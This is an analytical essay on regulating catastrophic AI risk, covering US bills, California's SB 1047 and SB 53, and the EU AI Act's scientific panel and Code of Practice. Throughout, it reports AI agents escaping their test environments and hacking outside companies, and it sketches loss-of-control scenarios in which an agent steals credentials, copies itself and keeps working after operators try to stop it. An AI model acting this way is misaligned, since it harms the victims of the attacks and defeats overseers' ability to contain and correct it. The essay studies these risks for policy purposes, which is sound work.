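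The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year to be covered. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

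Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But it covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The July breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. A sensible amendment would cover any incident in which a system leaves its test environment, since the danger to outsiders does not depend on why the developer was running the system.

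In November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed the American AI Security Act, which would make government review compulsory and give the NSA 30 days, or 60 if necessary, to examine a covered model before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The bill would close the main gap in the June order, which lets developers decline review. Its reviews would still cover cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers but not loss of control.

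The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the result does not show how many of these voters feared a catastrophe and how many were worried about electricity bills. Obernolte still hopes that the House will pass a version of the summer's legislation before the Democrats take over on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The legislation would give CAISI $100 million a year until 2029.

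Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement and widens incident reporting. It would also override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the original would have stopped states from adding their own duties in the areas it covered. She published a summary on 19 November, but there was still no text a week later.

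The new category would bring one of the insiders' main concerns into federal law. It would also cover work inside a company, because a developer could use a self-improving system for months before releasing anything. Congress could require disclosure without an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. A company could report how much of its research is done by AI systems, which decisions still need a person's approval and how often a system has acted outside its instructions. It is harder to decide when that information should stop the work. Until someone develops the measures that the Institute for Security and Technology found missing, auditors would have to use their own judgement, and Congress would have to decide whether companies must follow it.

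## California: from the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

While Congress debated its bills, California already had a law on catastrophic risks from AI. The state has unusual influence because 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based there. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict safety bill, SB 1047, and asked for better evidence. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53. By November 2026 he wanted powers that in some ways went further than those in the bill he had vetoed.

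### The bill and the veto

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered only the largest and most expensive AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), their developers would have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have required outside audits and created a state board to oversee the models.

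Developers would still have chosen many of their own precautions under SB 1047. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mainly required any company spending $100 million on a model to publish safety protocols and follow them.

Newsom could not simply defer to expert opinion, because experts disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, criticised it, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. The companies were split too. Crowell's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* lists Anthropic among the supporters and Meta and OpenAI among the opponents.

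In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computation instead of by actual risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted the rules to account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

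Computation is a poor measure of danger, but that is a reason to cover more models rather than none. Newsom was also relying on his own prediction, since he gave no evidence that small models would become so dangerous. Rules based on where a model is used would miss some of the worst risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 escaped from a test inside OpenAI, before any hospital or bank had used the model.

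Newsom's main complaint was that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, which most naturally means a record of how fast capabilities have grown, extended into the future. AISI has since produced such a record for hacking, but extending it requires a forecast, and the record does not show how much damage more capable models would do.

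Meeting Newsom's demand for evidence in full would have required a trend in dangerous capabilities and an estimate of the harm at each level. Newsom would also have had to say what level of risk justified regulation. He never did, so it is unclear whether any evidence would have been enough. The state would have learned more about what the models could do from the vetoed bill's safety plans and audits, which could have provided some of the evidence he wanted.

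In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks", a phrase Lutnick later used in CAISI's mandate. These positions are compatible only if something short of a catastrophe can demonstrate the risk. Wiener's office replied that leading AI experts had helped write the bill and that it was absurd to imply the bill had no basis in evidence.

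### The working group

Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to lead a study of how the state should govern the most capable models. Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Chayes was a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The results were published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

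The report has 23 authors, 14 of them from Stanford and the rest from Berkeley and Carnegie. None lists an AI company as an employer. One of the three leaders had publicly opposed SB 1047, but the reviewers of the draft included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who hold very different views on catastrophic risk. The report does not use structured elicitation and gives no probabilities. It says that some experts think the worst harms are decades away and others think they could come within months. It takes no position on any bill.

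Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should consider historical comparisons, simulations and attempts to make a system fail, as well as harm that has already occurred. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. This example supports the general principle, but it is an easy case because physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear fission. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no comparable theory exists for AI.

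The report comes closest to Newsom's trajectory analysis in its survey of what had changed since the veto, much of which comes from the developers. In February 2025 Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. In April OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks.

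These statements combine test results with the companies' forecasts. The biological warnings may have come too early, since the laboratory trial that began that June found no clear benefit to novices from the models of the time. The trial measured "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Bommasani and colleagues had rightly recommended this comparison for checking such warnings.

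#### Lessons from older industries

Bommasani and colleagues also draw on three historical cases. One is the internet, which its designers built for a small, trusted community. Researchers warned early that its security was weak. In 1988 a student released a program meant only to count connected machines, but it spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, the weaknesses were very hard to remove.

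The other two cases concern companies that hid what they knew. Research in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own studies while publicly emphasising doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. Oil companies modelled global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s but told the public that the science was uncertain. The most useful early evidence in the oil case was a forecast, because most of the damage had not yet happened.

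The three cases show that early warnings can be right and that companies can suppress them, but not how often such warnings are right, because Bommasani and colleagues chose cases in which the danger was real. If ten technologies attract similar warnings and three prove dangerous, a study of only those three will make every warning look sound. Bommasani and colleagues also discuss successful rules on pesticides, building safety and seat belts, but a better test would include warnings that proved false.

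The California Report on Frontier AI Policy compares AI with tobacco, and the comparison fits only in part. AI developers, like tobacco companies, know more than the public about their products, but in 2026 many of the loudest warnings about AI came from developers' own staff. The report is careful not to attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

#### What the group recommended

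The recommendations are based on "trust but verify". Developers should disclose how they obtain data, protect their models and test them before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. Outside evaluators need legal protection so they can look for faults without fear of being sued, and employees need protection if they report dangers.

The group also wanted a system for reporting harm after release. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* compares the idea with the incident registers used in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that computation is an imperfect measure for setting thresholds and advised the state to be ready to replace the measure as well as adjust the number.

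### What SB 53 requires

Wiener used the group's framework for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against it and Anthropic supported it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the kinds of incident covered: a model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The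 law therefore covers loss of control, although California had seen no deaths from it. The definition excludes dangers from information that is already public.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The federal FRONTIER Act uses the same figure, which is ten times the European Union's. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom thus accepted a threshold based on computing power a year after objecting to one. Because SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, a badly placed threshold does less harm.

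Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) sets out four main duties. Developers must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk;
- publish a report before they release a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office, within 15 days or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

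Some of these terms are much easier to check than others:

| Term in the law | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Measurement, from the developer's records |
| $500 million in revenue | Measurement, from the company's accounts |
| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | A count after the incident, an estimate before it |
| Expert-level help with a weapon | Tests, and judgement about what would help a real attacker |
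| "Foreseeable and material" | Judgement |

SB 53 uses measurements to determine which companies it covers, but relies on judgement to determine which risks those companies must address. Suppose a developer's staff estimate a one in 1,000 chance per year that its model will contribute to a catastrophic incident, while outside experts estimate one in 50. The law does not specify whether either risk is "material". US aviation rules, by contrast, set a numerical limit on the probability of the failures they are meant to prevent.

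The wording sets a lower bar than some alternatives. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts it with a proposed New York bill that required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If "probable" meant more likely than not, hardly any forecast of an AI catastrophe would meet that test, but a one-in-50 risk could still be foreseeable and material.

Lawmakers also had to decide how the law would keep up with the technology. An earlier draft would have allowed the attorney general to change the definition of a large developer by issuing a rule (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier models and developers each year from 2027 and recommends changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. This gives the legislature more control, but it may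 take a year to act, and the best models can change several times in that time.

The law's biggest weakness is that nobody has to check what the developers write. The July 2025 draft required yearly outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the attorney general would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion to discover that a company had broken its own commitments. It also quotes Newsom's admission that the law "does a little, not enough". Companies also write their own frameworks, so a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising little.

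### How much proof to demand

SB 53 follows one side's advice in a wider argument about "evidence-based AI policy", although the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Bommasani, Li, Chayes, Cuéllar, Narayanan and others argued in *Science* in 2025 that evidence should guide policy and that policy should produce more evidence. A government that knows too little to ban a model can still require its developer to publish test results, then use them to decide what to do next.

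Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. In a hypothetical case, AI-assisted fraud costs thousands of people money every year, while an AI-assisted epidemic has a 1% chance each year of killing a million people, or 10,000 expected deaths a year. A government that waits for observed harm can act on the fraud within months, but it will act on the epidemic only after a million people have died, which will take a century on average.

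Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Their examples are tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, two of the industries in the California report. Both groups of researchers conclude that governments should act early to obtain evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals for obtaining it, and find that seven governments, including those of the United States, the UK and the EU, could do much more.

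The main difference between the groups is that Bommasani and colleagues worry more about poorly designed rules, while Casper and colleagues worry more about delay. This difference matters little for a disclosure law, which is useful and imposes little burden on either view. It matters far more for a decision to halt a model, because people who agree on collecting evidence may still disagree about how much of it would justify a halt.

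SB 53 was an early test of the shared idea. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called its measures "evidence-generating". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) called the law a useful first step but recommended better evaluation, fuller incident reports, and a response to AI that automates its own development.

The law exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests. This may encourage candour, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the state's conclusions. Few people have the expertise to check them anyway, and many of them move between the institutions involved. Since working on the Carnegie report, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and a co-writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports.

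### The incidents of 2026

The law's definition of an incident soon looked too narrow. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), developers generally had to report only incidents that involved deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so a similar event might not have to be reported.

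Near misses are valuable evidence, as the NRC found with reactors. Suppose AI agents escape from tests 60 times a year and one escape in 600 leads to a catastrophe, which averages one catastrophe a decade. A state that receives reports only of deaths would usually see nothing for years. If it receives reports of every escape, it can count them and see whether the number is rising, though experts must still estimate what fraction of escapes lead to catastrophe.

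In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to use these organisations or auditors.

On 18 September, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which set deadlines in 2027 for putting both laws into practice and gave agencies two months to recommend stronger laws. Their recommendations were to cover auditors working inside developers' laboratories, independent checks of safety frameworks, a "kill switch" and wider reporting of loss-of-control incidents. He justified the order by citing apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, agents that had hacked other companies (sometimes undetected for months), and calls from industry leaders for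 a slower pace.

The agencies consulted four outside experts: the former White House officials Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, and the professors Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich. The state published the recommendations in November. In several respects they return to the bill that Newsom had vetoed:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers write their own plans | Developers write their own frameworks | The state sets minimum standards |
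| Outside audits | Required | Not required | Required, by licensed auditors |
| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No requirement | Developers must be able to do it, and the state can order it |

Developers would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the state might assign auditors to developers, so that companies could not choose the most lenient ones. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. Assigned auditors would feel less of that pressure, since they could report problems without losing the next contract.

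#### Evidence for a shutdown

The shutdown power depends heavily on expert judgement. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court.

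Suppose that switching off a widely used model costs $50 million a day and would prevent an attack that does $1 billion of damage, the figure in SB 53. A one-day shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of an attack that day is above 5%. A court might well think that a 10% chance fell short of "compelling" evidence, although acting on it would save $50 million in expectation. Casper and colleagues describe this problem. But officials who shut down models every time the chance of an attack was 5% would be wrong 19 times out of 20 and might soon lose public support. The state could reduce the conflict by setting a lower standard of evidence for brief or partial restrictions than for a long shutdown.

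The proposal on recursive self-improvement rests on even less direct evidence. It would let the state cap the practice because some experts believe it makes systems more dangerous. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. Officials could track this figure, but they would still need experts to say what level was unsafe.

Newsom had therefore moved a long way from the "demonstrable risks" of his veto message. New evidence explains some of the change, since in 2024 no AI agent was known to have escaped a test and attacked a real company. But the politics had also changed. Voters were alarmed, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to accept outside monitors, and Newsom was widely expected to run for president against a federal policy he called reckless. The incidents are good evidence for better containment and faster reporting, but weaker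 evidence for a cap on self-improvement.

The recommendations need the legislature's approval. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI that month, before any such approval, to hold it legally responsible for its agents' cyberattacks. On 23 November Newsom announced that his administration had drafted a bill and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Acting in January would give lawmakers more time to decide what evidence a shutdown should require.

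## The European Union: systemic risk and the scientific panel

If California gains its shutdown power, a court may have to decide how much evidence justifies acting before a catastrophe. Courts in the European Union have dealt with similar questions for decades, because EU law includes the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a risk before scientists agree on how serious it is. The EU's AI Act also gives a panel of scientists a formal way to warn the regulator about a model.

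### What the courts require

The leading case, *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. In 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, banned the additive, although nobody had conclusively shown that it endangered human health. Pfizer sued, and in September 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance rejected all its claims, according to a summary by the UN Environment Programme.

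The judgment sets a minimum standard of evidence. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case law, quotes the court as saying that authorities do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" of a risk but may not take "a purely hypothetical approach". They must first obtain a scientific assessment of how likely and how serious the harm would be. They then make a political decision about how much risk the public should bear, though they may not insist on zero risk.

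The Council had rejected the opinion of its own scientific committee, which saw no immediate danger from virginiamycin. The court allowed this because the Council had given scientific reasons of a comparable standard, as an authority must when it rejects its experts' opinion. Judges mostly check the authority's reasoning rather than redo the science. American courts often treat an agency's predictions the same way.

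This rule is harder to apply to a harm that no existing model can cause. Virginiamycin was already in the feed, but an assessment of future AI also needs a forecast that a dangerous model will exist. An official might want to restrict a kind of training because later models might spread across hijacked computers and resist shutdown for months. If her only argument is that more intelligent beings tend to dominate less intelligent ones, a court would probably call it conjecture. She would do better to break the claim into steps and give evidence for each.

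In September 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI took roughly this approach in its first brief, which examined the Hugging Face breach. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026) summarises the findings. The panel identified three conditions for loss of control and found all of them in the breach: a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

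That evidence probably makes the risk more than "purely hypothetical". The official would still have to assess how likely models are to become capable enough to resist shutdown for months. Measured trends in hacking ability would help, if she stated how uncertain it is that they will continue. A court would probably accept such an assessment as grounds for requiring developers to contain their models and report escapes. It might well reject a ban on training, because EU law also requires a measure to be proportionate to its aim.

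The *Pfizer* judgment protects companies from false alarms better than it protects the public from delay. A company can ask a court to annul a restriction based on conjecture, but the judgment mainly determines when authorities are allowed to act, rather than when they are required to.

### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the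 standard rises as models improve.

The harm need not have happened yet. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" leaves room for expert judgement, but like California's "foreseeable and material", it does not specify how likely the harm must be.

To make the definition usable, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous before the duties apply.

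The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- the model's size, training data and computing power;
- the kinds of input and output it handles;
- its benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools;
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it;
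- the number of registered end-users.

This partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because the Commission could designate a small model that was unusually good at hacking. But the criteria describe a model's properties and how widely people use it, not how likely it is to cause harm. The number of users is a particularly poor guide to the risk of loss of control, since a model could escape from its developer's computers before it had any customers.

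### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's 60 members serve for two years and advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Most work at universities, and the others work for public bodies, research organisations or civil society groups, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës of Belgium.

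The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for an AI developer or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission must try to appoint one to three experts from each EU country and from each of three associated countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Nationals of all these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, and they hold 49 of the 60 seats.

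In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply a suitable expert on the most advanced models. Zenner wanted people from outside the AI companies who had tested such models directly. The final list includes some, such as Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI. However, outside testers often depend on developers for access to models, so they may lack the independence that the rules require.

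The independence rule covers ties to AI developers but not every other interest. Moës, for example, heads The Future Society, which has publicly urged EU leaders to enforce the Act in full. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor on the list, is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. Both positions are relevant if the panel has to decide whether to recommend action or criticise the office's decisions, though neither makes a member's judgement wrong.

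The panel also overlaps with other expert bodies. Yoshua Bengio, a member, also co-chairs the UN's panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. He and two other members, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald, helped lead the drafting of the EU's code on AI safety. These experts know the evidence well, but an official who hears the same warning from all these bodies should not treat it as several independent opinions.

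### How a qualified alert works

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, but "concrete identifiable" is more demanding and seems to exclude a general fear about where the technology is heading.

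Article 90 requires an alert to name a contact at the model's developer, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. The panel may add other relevant information, including evidence it gathered itself, but it does not have to give a probability.

After the Hugging Face breach, the panel could have written an alert about the OpenAI models involved, describing how the agents escaped and explaining why similar agents might attack European companies. An alert about recursive self-improvement in general would be much harder to issue, because there would be no single model or developer to name. The experts' most far-reaching concerns are therefore the hardest to turn into an alert, although the panel can raise them in its ordinary advice.

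Issuing an alert requires a majority of all members, not just of those who vote. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, so if only 45 take part, 69% of them must agree. This rule should prevent a handful of worried experts from starting an investigation, but it could also block a warning on a specialised subject that few members feel able to judge. The panel may adopt a "silence procedure", which would make a majority easier to reach by counting members who do not object as agreeing.

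The panel may need documents that only the developer has. A member leading one of its tasks can, with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, ask the Commission to demand them. The member must show in the request that the task would be impossible without the documents. The AI Office may refuse but has to explain why.

Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or take steps towards restricting it. If it first asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the panel answers. Before acting, the office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures. If the office decides against action, it closes the alert.

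The regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert. This is strange, since the office must give reasons for refusing a request for documents. In *Pfizer*, the Council could depart from expert advice because it gave a scientific explanation. The office should also have to give one when it closes an alert, especially if more than thirty scientists have agreed on the warning.

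The Commission's account of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026 mentions no alert. The Commission can withhold confidential material, so it could have received an alert without announcing it.

### Loss of control under the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but says little about how. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Meta did not, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk.

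The chapter requires every developer that signs the code to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, using what they know about their own and similar models, past incidents and near misses, and information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.

The developer writes scenarios for each risk. In one loss-of-control scenario, an agent steals a password, copies itself to rented computers and keeps working after its operators try to stop it.

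The developer then gathers evidence that does not come from testing its own model. The methods suggested in the chapter include literature reviews, incident records, forecasts, and interviews or panels with experts. These are examples, so a developer could omit forecasts or expert panels if its other research was adequate. The suggested forecasts cover general trends, such as computing power and energy use, rather than the chance of a catastrophe.

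The developer must then use the best available methods to evaluate what the model can do and, where relevant, what it tends to do. In this case, it might test whether the model can copy itself and how often it evades restrictions. It must normally also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none.

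#### Combining the evidence

The developer combines the scenarios, tests and other evidence in a risk model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. In an invented example, its agents perform a million tasks a year. Tests suggest that the agents try to evade restrictions in one task in 10,000, or 100 times a year, and that one attempt in 50 succeeds. The developer should therefore expect two successful attempts a year.

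No test shows how often an escape would become a catastrophe, so the developer asks three experts. It also considers stronger containment, which would let only one attempt in 500 succeed:

| Expert's estimate that an escape becomes a catastrophe | Yearly risk with current containment | Yearly risk with stronger containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
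| 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |

Stronger containment cuts the risk tenfold whichever expert is right, so the tests are useful for choosing a safeguard. But the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100, which makes the overall risk very uncertain. The code also allows a verbal estimate such as "moderate", so the developer does not have to calculate or publish such figures.

#### Who decides what is acceptable

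The developer then judges whether the risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if it finds that it is. The chapter requires it to set measurable levels in advance, defined mainly by capabilities, and to explain why they are appropriate. A model might reach one level, for example, if it can copy itself to an outside computer without help. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors, including tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability.

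If the developer had chosen a limit of one in 1,000 a year, stronger containment would be enough according to the first two experts but not the third. To leave a generous safety margin, the developer would have to follow the third expert and add more safeguards. The code does not set the limit or specify which expert's estimate to use. It also relies on capability levels, so it is open to the objection Murray and colleagues made to company thresholds, that capability is only a source of risk.

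The developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. Outsiders with access could check this forecast. If the developer predicts 2029 and the model arrives in 2027, the AI Office has a reason to trust its next forecast less.

The developer sends the AI Office its risk framework and a report on the model, but does not need the office's approval before release, whereas the owner of a nuclear plant needs a licence from the NRC. The AI Office can challenge the developer's judgement later, and the Commission can ultimately restrict or withdraw the model.

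### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. MLex reported that in the meantime the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate possible violations. This could hardly have worked, because the panel did not exist for the first ten months of that period.

According to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials told reporters in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their models' attacks on outside organisations before the public learned of them. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

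By October the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies. The ten or so with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty received questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate the models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the models had become so advanced that they were increasingly difficult to evaluate.

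On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about loss of control, recursive self-improvement and how well people can monitor models. It then contributed questions for further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say how often their models had escaped containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

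This may be more useful than an alert would have been. The AI Office already knew about the attacks, so it mainly needed help deciding what to ask. A full count of escapes would also give experts a better basis for estimating the risk than the few cases that became public.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. By late November there was no public sign that the Commission had fined anyone or restricted a model over the attacks.

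The Commission may not have the power to do so. The attacks began during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the Act therefore does not cover the tests. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the companies had not planned to test their agents on real victims, so that wording does not fit these tests well. The Commission has a better argument if a developer's models were already on the market, because the developer must keep assessing their risks after release, and escapes by similar models are relevant evidence.

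This uncertainty is a serious flaw because loss of control could happen before a model is released. The EU could narrow the exemption to tests that stay contained, without affecting ordinary research.

### Is the regime too speculative?

In February 2025 Google and Meta criticised the draft code, and Meta's chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, called its requirements unworkable and technically infeasible, according to Portfolio's *Indul a nagy brüsszeli AI-hadjárat* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against extinction forecasts may support a deeper objection, that the code requires developers to estimate the probability of events that have no close precedent. On this view, a company might delay a useful model because of an estimate that nobody can justify.

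Virkkunen has some sympathy with the sceptics, though in August she called loss of control one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin (2026), *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). In October she said that when people in the industry warn of human extinction, it might be marketing, and that the present risks were mainly in cybersecurity (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). She added that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not sell it. This is a sensible reply, because it holds companies to their own judgement without requiring her to decide whether they are right about extinction.

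Some experts deny that the danger is speculative. At an event during the UN General Assembly in September, Moës and Gleave attributed the absence of a major catastrophe to chance or to the narrow goals of the models involved, according to El Cronista's *UN*. The breaches show that models can escape and attack, but there are too few known cases to tell much about how often an escape would end in catastrophe. Even if one in 100 escapes ended that way, there would be a 95% chance of five in a row without a catastrophe.

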